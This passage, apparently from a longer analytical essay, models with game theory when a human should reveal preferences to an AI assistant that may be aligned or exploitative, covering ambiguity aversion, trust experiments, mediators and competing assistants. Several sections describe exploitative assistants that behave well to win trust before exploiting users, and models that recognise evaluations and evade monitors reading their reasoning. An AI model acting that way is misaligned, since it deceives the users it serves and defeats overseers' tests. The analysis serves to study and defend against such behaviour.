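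This delay does her no harm as long as the assistant can never take more than 30, because she gets 10 a round in the meantime and the loss comes later. Delay becomes dangerous when each disclosure adds to the damage the assistant can do, as a postcode and a date of birth together reveal more than either alone. With t and δ both at 0.9, disclosure is worth the risk if she would lose no more than 100 in an immediate attack. If the attack comes after five good rounds, the limit is about 239. So if six disclosures together could do more than about eight times the damage of one, she would do better to stay silent, even though the risk of an immediate attack would have been worth taking.

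The assistant has a reason to wait in this situation. If it gains what she loses and also has a δ of 0.9, it will serve her for another round if her next disclosure raises what it can take from 30 to more than about 44. As with growing stakes, it would pass a trivial test and wait for a larger gain.

### Fear of unknown probabilities

In these calculations, the human is as willing to act on a guess of 0.9 as on a measured frequency of 0.9. But many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows how this aversion makes people more inclined to keep doing what they already do.

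In their example, a player can take a safe payoff of slightly more than 1 or play one of two guessing games against an opponent who picks heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. Opponents choose heads half the time, so the games are worth 1.5 and 2 on average. A player who doesn't mind unknown odds always ends up in the high-stakes game, because whatever she believes about her opponents, she expects one of her two guesses there to be worth at least 2, which is the most the low-stakes game can pay.

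But suppose a player has played the low-stakes game long enough to know that it pays 1.5 on average. She doesn't know how often opponents choose heads in the other game, so the payoff from a given guess there could average anything from 0 to 4. If she dislikes unknown odds enough, she stays in the low-stakes game. A player who has no experience of either game, and who judges every action by its worst possible average payoff, may never leave the safe option.

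Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity. Repeating an action removes uncertainty about its average payoff, but not about the payoffs of untried actions. Their proof assumes players can observe their own payoffs.

The same thing happens to a human who gets 8 from silence every time. Suppose she thinks t could be anything from 0.94 to 1. At the midpoint, 0.97, she would expect 8.8 from disclosure. If she goes by the worst case, she expects 7.6 and stays silent. Waiting won't narrow the range, because both types of assistant treat her alike while she is silent. Looking further ahead may not help either. With δ = 0.9, a test is worthwhile if t is at least 0.846. But if she thinks t could be as low as 0.8 and judges by the worst case, she will never test, however patient she is.

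*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) looks at how people get into this position. According to the paper, ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experiments and makes people more likely to get stuck in "certainty traps". Even when ambiguity aversion doesn't change which actions can be self-confirming, it can make a person more likely to end up with a bad one.

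There is some evidence that people differ in this way when they decide whom to trust. *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior* reports an experiment in which 37 people first chose among gambles, which measured their attitudes to known and unknown odds. They then decided how much of $10 to entrust to each of six partners, some more reliable than others. People who were more tolerant of unknown odds behaved more cooperatively.

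Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers players who fear that every model they have thought of may be wrong. A human might, for example, suspect that assistants come in types she has never imagined. In that setting, contrary to the theorem, greater aversion to uncertainty doesn't always enlarge the set of equilibria. The theorem holds again under two extra assumptions, one of which is that players can observe their own payoffs. Better feedback still shrinks the set. For instance, a customer who could see afterwards what everybody else paid could hold fewer mistaken beliefs.

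### What she can work out from the assistant's payoffs

A player can sometimes rule out a false fear by considering what the other player wants. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) gives an example in which the first player can end the game or hand the next move to a second player. She fears one of the second player's two possible responses, so she ends the game. Ending it is self-confirming because she never finds out whether the fear is justified. But the feared response would be bad for the second player too. If the first player knows this, she should expect the other response and hand over the move.

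Dekel and colleagues build this reasoning into a stricter equilibrium, in which players expect others to act in their own interests even in situations that have not yet arisen. This expectation doesn't apply to a player who has already done something unexpected, because his behavior suggests that his payoffs aren't what the others thought.

For the human, this rules out the belief that an aligned assistant would misuse an honest report. It also helps with the fear that an exploitative assistant is waiting for her to disclose her preferences. If she knows that such an assistant would gain exactly what she loses, she can infer that it wouldn't have given her generic service for years without a good chance that she would disclose them. Those years of service are then evidence that the assistant is aligned, and her distrust shouldn't last. She can't infer this if she thinks the assistant might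 be earning a fee of 2 a round.

However, she is mainly unsure which payoffs her assistant has, whereas the players in Dekel and colleagues' model know each other's payoffs and are unsure of each other's actions. The human could work out exactly how each type of assistant would act and still have no idea whether t is 0.9 or 0.99.

### An experiment on missing feedback

Psychologists have tested whether a lack of feedback sustains distrust between people. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, used a trust game, in which one person can keep a sum of money or hand it to a stranger. If she hands it over, the sum grows, and the stranger can share it equally or keep it all. According to Dean's *The Trust Gap*, the study had 120 participants, each with €7.50 that would grow to €30 if handed over, so a participant whose trust was rewarded would end up with €15.

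The participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one. One group never learned what the strangers had done. Another found out only about the strangers they had trusted, as usually happens in life. A third group always found out. All the participants estimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy, both beforehand and at the end.

On average, participants expected 52% of the strangers to share the money, but 80% did. Those who always learned the outcome raised their estimate to 71% and handed over their money 70.1% of the time. Those who learned the outcome only after trusting, or never learned it, remained more cynical. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that the bias vanished with full feedback, but on Dean's figures it shrank from 28 percentage points to 9.

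Later studies have repeatedly found the same underestimation. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report 51 studies in seminars for senior managers at an international bank, and in every one the managers underestimated how trustworthy people were by at least 15%. Across their studies, about 75% of people honour trust, and others underestimate this by 20% to 30%. These results confirm that people are too cynical, but of the studies cited here, only the 2010 experiment tests whether missing feedback is the reason.

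People also trust more often than their beliefs justify, so they get some of the feedback they would otherwise miss. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two earlier studies in which participants put the chance that a stranger would return their money at 45% and 59%. The true figures were 79% and 90%. Judging by the odds participants demanded in an ordinary lottery, only 30% of them should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did in the first study and 56% in the second. Dunning and colleagues think this happens because people are reluctant to insult a stranger by questioning his character. If users feel less of this reluctance towards software, untested distrust may last longer with an assistant than with a person, although these studies didn't look at that.

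Feedback doesn't always restore trust in AI either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with a system that temporarily made errors. Once the errors stopped, the joint performance of people and AI returned to its earlier level, as did people's self-reported reliance on the system, but their reported trust didn't recover. These were errors of competence, so the result is only indirect evidence of how people would treat an assistant whose motives they doubted. It does suggest that some users would resume giving an assistant information long before they said they trusted it.

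### When caution is right anyway

Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* sums up another explanation for this cynicism as "better safe than sorry". On this view, people underestimate others because misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust, and low expectations protect them from the worse mistake.

In the laboratory, trusting an unreliable stranger and distrusting a reliable one cost about the same. A participant who handed over €7.50 either gained another €7.50 or lost the money, so trusting was profitable on average if more than half of the strangers were reliable. When 80% were reliable, handing over the money returned €12 on average, so participants who kept it because they expected betrayal gave up an average of €4.50 each time.

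When both types of assistant give generic service to a human who stays silent, withholding her preference from an aligned assistant leaves her 2 worse off. Revealing it to an exploitative one leaves her 38 worse off, because she loses 30 instead of gaining 8. The second mistake is 19 times as bad, so she needs a trust of 0.95 to reveal her preference. If assistants were only as reliable as the strangers in the videos, she would be right to stay silent, and even testing the assistant would not be worthwhile unless she could easily replace it.

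But the threshold already accounts for the difference between the two mistakes, so a human who also lowers her estimate of t to be safe counts the danger twice. A customer with good evidence that t is 0.97 should disclose her preference, and if she rounds t down to 0.9 out of caution, she loses 0.8 a round. If her honest estimate is 0.9, she can keep quiet in a single round without believing anything false, and she will still see that a test is worthwhile if she expects to use the assistant more than three times.

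## Changes to the game that make honest reporting safer

In the running example, when the human's trust t is 0.7, she does better to keep her preference to herself. Careful reasoning won't change that, so the game has to change. Honest reporting is worthwhile only if t is at least L/(v + L), so it helps to raise t with better evidence about the assistant, or to lower L by limiting what the assistant can do. It may also help to change how she reports, for example by using a go-between, choosing among several assistants, or letting the assistant ask first.

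### Evidence about the assistant

Suppose a consumer group tests the assistant before she uses it. An aligned assistant always passes, and an exploitative one passes with probability q. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises her trust from t to

t / (t + (1 − t) · q).

If she starts at 0.7, the result depends heavily on q.

| Chance that an exploitative assistant passes | Her trust after a pass | Her best choice |
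|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | Say nothing |
| 90% | 0.72 | Say nothing |
| 50% | 0.82 | Say nothing |
| 30% | 0.89 | Tell it |
| 10% | 0.96 | Tell it |

When exploitative assistants pass the test nine times in ten, a pass hardly changes the human's belief about whether her assistant is aligned. A failure proves that it is exploitative, because aligned assistants never fail in this example. Three assistants in a hundred fail, and avoiding them raises her average payoff from 1.1 to 1.55. The whole gain comes from these failures, since after a pass she does what she would have done without the test.

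More tests help a great deal if an exploitative assistant's results on different tests are independent. Twelve passes in a row would then raise her trust above 0.882, the point beyond which she prefers telling the truth to staying silent. But if 90% of exploitative assistants recognise every test and the other 10% fail the first one, her trust rises to 0.72 after one pass and stays there however many more tests the assistant passes.

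Developers do find that their models recognise tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it was being tested) than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its scores on most alignment evaluations were about the same. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. Bayes' rule supports his conclusion if a model with bad aims would use its awareness to pass, because q has then gone up and the same score is weaker evidence of alignment than before.

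Awareness of being tested isn't itself a sign of bad aims, because an aligned assistant may recognise a test and behave no differently. OpenAI treats this awareness as one form of *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given. OpenAI says that metagaming is harmless in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring, and that it may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning. Testers who count visible signs of awareness may therefore underestimate how often models recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated in September, similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

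Tests that look like ordinary use give better evidence. If a tester poses as a customer who wants A, an exploitative assistant that wants to pass has to serve her properly, losing 10 and giving up the 30 it would expect from a real customer. It will do this for every customer only if it expects a larger gain later, as it may when the stakes grow.

### Limits on what the assistant can do

Some protections work whatever the assistant's aims are. A shop might charge everybody the same price, a bank might cap what the assistant can spend, or a law might let customers cancel a purchase within two weeks. If such limits reduce the most the human can lose from 30 to 10, she loses an average of 5 instead of 15 to an exploitative assistant that has to guess her preference, and all her thresholds fall. The last column of the table shows the case where the limits also hinder an aligned assistant, reducing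 the value of tailored service from 10 to 9.

| Trust she needs | Loss of 30 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 10, service of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For honesty to beat lying | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| To use the assistant and say nothing | 0.652 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| To prefer honesty to silence | 0.882 | 0.714 | 0.833 |

At a trust of 0.8, the limits move her from silence, with a payoff of 3.4, to honesty, with a payoff of 6. But losing even 1 in service undoes much of this, because telling an aligned assistant her preference gained her only 2. If the limits cut that gain by two-thirds, as they do the extra harm, she is still safer than before, but she again needs a trust of 0.882 before she will say what she wants.

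An exploitative assistant will also look for gaps in the limits. For instance, a spending cap doesn't stop it from selling her preference to somebody else. If it finds a gap half the time and can then take the full 30, her expected loss is 20 and the honesty threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

The human can also delegate only certain types of problem to the assistant. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) compares this with delegating every decision. If she and the assistant would face the same mix of problems, delegating everything is rational only when their values match almost perfectly. Delegating selected types can be rational with moderate misalignment, provided the assistant has a large enough advantage in information or abilities. When greater abilities change which problems the assistant faces, a capable but misaligned one can even be a better choice than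 a perfectly aligned one that can do little.

In the running example, greater reach raises v, which lowers the honesty threshold. But it often also helps an exploitative assistant, and if L rises in proportion to v, the threshold doesn't change.

A third kind of limit restricts what the assistant learns. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who decides which facts about patients to reveal to an AI before it predicts how much they need treatment. The paper shows that the designer should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave all other patients undistinguished. A marker for a rare and serious disease might qualify. Because the designer chooses which true facts to pass on, this is a model of selective disclosure, not cheap talk. It fits a hospital with records better than a customer whose statements are the assistant's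 only evidence.

### A go-between that garbles the report

A mediator, in the economic sense, is a neutral party that hears the human's report and privately recommends an action to the assistant. It doesn't know the truth and can't force the assistant to do anything. Goltsman and Pavlov show that a mediator can help by adding noise to the report.

In the wedding present example, suppose the assistant has a known bias of $250. It learns nothing from the human directly, because she would always want to understate. Goltsman and Pavlov's best scheme for two listeners who both have this bias deals with each listener separately, so it also works for one.

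The human tells the go-between whether she wants to spend more than $833. If she does, it recommends $1,000. If she doesn't, it recommends $667 nine times in ten and $1,000 the tenth time. An assistant that receives a recommendation of $1,000 knows that one in three of these comes from somebody who wanted less than $833. The average customer behind the recommendation wants $750, so with its bias of $250 the assistant is happy to spend $1,000. The average customer behind the other recommendation wants $417, so it is happy to spend $667. (Goltsman and Pavlov's text gives this second action as 5/12, or $417, which omits the bias that their own formula adds.)

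The human has no reason to mislead the go-between. She prefers $1,000 to $667 if she wants more than $833, and $667 if she wants less. If she wants exactly $833, both amounts are $167 away. Without the noise, an assistant that heard "more than $833" would spend $1,167. A human who wanted $900 would then claim to want less than $833, so the reports would no longer separate those who want more from those who want less. The noise makes a high report less convincing, so the assistant overreacts to it less.

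The go-between reduces her expected loss from 0.146 to 0.125. If the assistant knew her exact wishes, her loss would be 0.063, so the go-between achieves about a quarter of the reduction that perfect information would.

The go-between also helps when she doesn't know the assistant's bias. An assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or to have a bias of $500 has an average bias of $250, and it too learns nothing from her directly. If the go-between passes on an estimate of $750 or $417 by the same rule, and each type of assistant adds its own bias, her expected loss falls from 0.208 to 0.188. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that a go-between who makes public recommendations to two listeners faces the same problem as with one listener of average bias. Applying this to one assistant of unknown type goes beyond their proof, but it works here because the losses are quadratic.

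Adding noise to her report does not help her against an exploitative assistant. Suppose a go-between in the running example swaps A and B in one report out of ten. The report the assistant receives then names the right product 90% of the time if she is honest and 10% of the time if she lies, so her expected payoff is 0.9 · (40t − 30) from honesty and 0.1 · (40t − 30) from lying. Honesty is still better only if t is above 0.75, and above that level the noise only makes the service worse. A go-between that sometimes withholds her report does not help either. Her average payoff then falls between her payoffs from honesty and silence, so she could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two herself.

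The human has to trust the go-between, because it hears her true report. If it is another AI system of unknown alignment, she has the original problem again. Goltsman and Pavlov offer a partial answer, since a coin toss can sometimes replace the go-between. With a bias of $250, the human first says whether her wish is extreme, meaning below about $21 or above about $932. If it is, she and the assistant toss a coin they can both see. On heads she says which extreme it is, and on tails she says nothing more.

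A customer who wants $300 might like to pretend she wants almost nothing, since the assistant would then spend only $261. But she would first have to claim an extreme wish, and the risk that the coin lands tails and the assistant spends $991 is enough to keep her honest. The coin lowers her expected loss from 0.146 to about 0.133, which is more than half the reduction the go-between achieves, without a third party hearing anything.

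### Competing assistants

A user who distrusts every assistant might still benefit from having several of them compete. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition among misaligned AIs can serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned AI would. In their model, the user must choose an action, and the AIs have information that would help her. Each provider commits to a rule for how its AI will reply at every point in a conversation. The user sees all the rules, talks to the AIs, and then acts. Every provider cares which action she takes, whether or not its own AI persuaded her.

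Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. Let ε be the largest gap between the two, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the user compares the models beforehand and then deals only with the best one. They prove that in every equilibrium she gets at most 2ε less utility than a perfectly aligned model would give her.

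Suppose ε is 0 and, in some equilibrium, she gets less than she would under the rule that is best for her. Any provider could switch to that rule, and she would then choose its model. Her utility is an average of the providers' utilities, so a change that makes her better off must also make at least one provider better off. That provider would switch, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

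If she talks to all the models instead of choosing one, the same guarantee holds whenever a perfectly aligned model could have led her to the best action. In another version, she commits to honestly reporting in every round how good she expects each action to be. This version is closest to a human reporting to an assistant, but Collina and colleagues assume her honesty instead of deriving it.

In their example of a market that meets the premise, a doctor consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model's objective combines good treatment with a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. The biases cancel out in the average if all the relevant companies take part, because one company's sale is another's loss. The wedding example can work the same way. If one assistant's ideal budget is $200 above the human's and another's is $200 below, the average of their losses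 exactly matches the human's own loss plus a constant.

But no mixture of three assistants that want to overspend by $100, $200 and $300 matches her preferences, and the closest is the $100 assistant alone. If every seller earns commission, they will all lean the same way, and adding more sellers won't help. Exploitative assistants are worse still, because each wants the opposite of what she wants, and so does any average of them. One exploitative assistant in a varied market doesn't break the premise, because it can have a weight of zero.

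Collina and colleagues tested the premise by measuring how well a mixture of models could match a target. For ethical judgments, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the human. It was prompted to rely on common sense and scored 1,000 scenarios from right to wrong. The misaligned AIs were the same model given 100 rephrasings of that prompt. For films, the target was people's average ratings, and the AIs were again 100 variations on one prompt.

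With all 100 AIs available, the best mixture had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI for ethics and about 75% lower for films. The mixtures used roughly 18 AIs for ethics and 26 for films. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single AI. Collina and colleagues also found that mixtures of language models matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. In simulations of the competition, users did at least as well as the theory predicts.

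These tests make the premise plausible for errors that scatter around the right answer. Rephrasing a prompt produces such errors almost by design, but it doesn't reproduce the shared bias of a hundred companies that all want to sell more. The improvement is also smaller than it sounds, since cutting mean squared error by 52% cuts the typical error by about 31%. And the theorem limits the largest gap, not the average one. In the running example, payoffs range from −30 to 10, so a gap of 5% would allow a shortfall of 4 points, which is more than the 2 points she gains by reporting honestly to an aligned assistant instead of staying silent.

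The bigger difficulty for a human with something to hide is that she has to see the rules the assistant follows. Collina and colleagues say that users observe these rules indirectly, by knowing which product they are using and how it has responded to them and others. Users can't learn the rules this way if the assistant behaves well only until the stakes are high, or only when it recognises an evaluation.

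A user with several assistants can also ask them all the same question, which is sensible when she is only receiving information but riskier when the question reveals something about her. Suppose each of three assistants is aligned with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If she tells one of them what she wants, her expected payoff is 8. If she tells all three, she almost certainly gets good service from at least one, worth 10, but each exploitative assistant can reduce her payoff by 30, so she expects about 10 − 3 · 0.05 · 30 = 5.5. Competition helps her most if she can compare the assistants before she tells any of them what she wants.

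### Questions from the assistant

In the basic game, the human speaks first. Having the assistant ask questions changes this order, and two recent papers explain what an assistant with good aims would gain from asking.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game in which neither the human nor the assistant sees everything. The assistant *interferes* if it chooses an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with otherwise the same effects. An assistant that shares her goals may interfere, but often doesn't. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine whose log is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. The best assistant turns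 the log on first, so she runs the experiment only when it will work, which is worth 0.5 on average. Without the log, her best choice is not to run it, which is worth 0.

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. They also find three reasons why other well-meaning assistants might. An assistant may hide one thing to signal something more important that only it knows. It may simplify a choice for a human who makes more mistakes when she has all the facts. Or it may hide facts to find out what she likes.

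That last reason applies to a human who picks whatever looks best at the moment. Suppose B is on sale today at such a low price that every customer would choose it. Her choice would then reveal nothing about her taste. If the assistant hides the sale, she picks her favourite and the assistant can serve her better next time, but she misses a bargain. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly, or if she plays optimally, taking into account what the assistant will learn from her choices. Letting her state her preferences does not remove the other two reasons.

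They also prove that interference makes her less certain but doesn't mislead her, as long as she knows how the assistant behaves or assigns the right probabilities to the ways it might behave. When the assistant's type is unknown, those probabilities are her trust, t. If she overestimates t, she will mistake a price hidden to overcharge her for a well-meant question.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) works out how much a generative AI system should ask a user before it produces anything. Users often leave details out, and the system fills them in using information about people in general. These guesses tend to suit the majority and fail people with unusual tastes. Questions correct this, but they take up users' time and especially burden those who want a quick answer, so the system shouldn't ask about everything. Because a person's preferences are often correlated,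 one answer can make other questions unnecessary.

In the running example, suppose 90% of customers want A, and answering a question lowers a customer's payoff by 1.5. If an aligned assistant doesn't ask, it will tailor its service to A, for an average payoff of 9. If it asks, everyone gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so it doesn't ask. Customers who want A then get 10, and those who want B get 0. An assistant that gave extra weight to the worst-served customers would ask. If A and B were equally popular, the assistant would ask even without this extra weight, because the alternative would be generic service, worth 8.

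Both papers assume an assistant at least broadly on the human's side. Emmons and colleagues give it the human's exact reward, and Park and colleagues have it balance how well it represents her preferences against the burden on her. In the game with a hidden type, a channel for the human to state her preferences is also what an exploitative assistant needs most. Both types want to ask, so the human learns nothing about the assistant from being asked.

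The human can learn about the assistant's alignment from the questions it asks. An aligned assistant's payoff falls when questions annoy her, so it won't ask for a fact that barely improves its service. An exploitative assistant that wants to pass for aligned must also avoid such questions. Either type would ask which dishwasher she prefers. But knowing the most she would pay is far more valuable to an exploitative assistant than to an aligned one, so an assistant that opens with that question gives her a reason to lower t.
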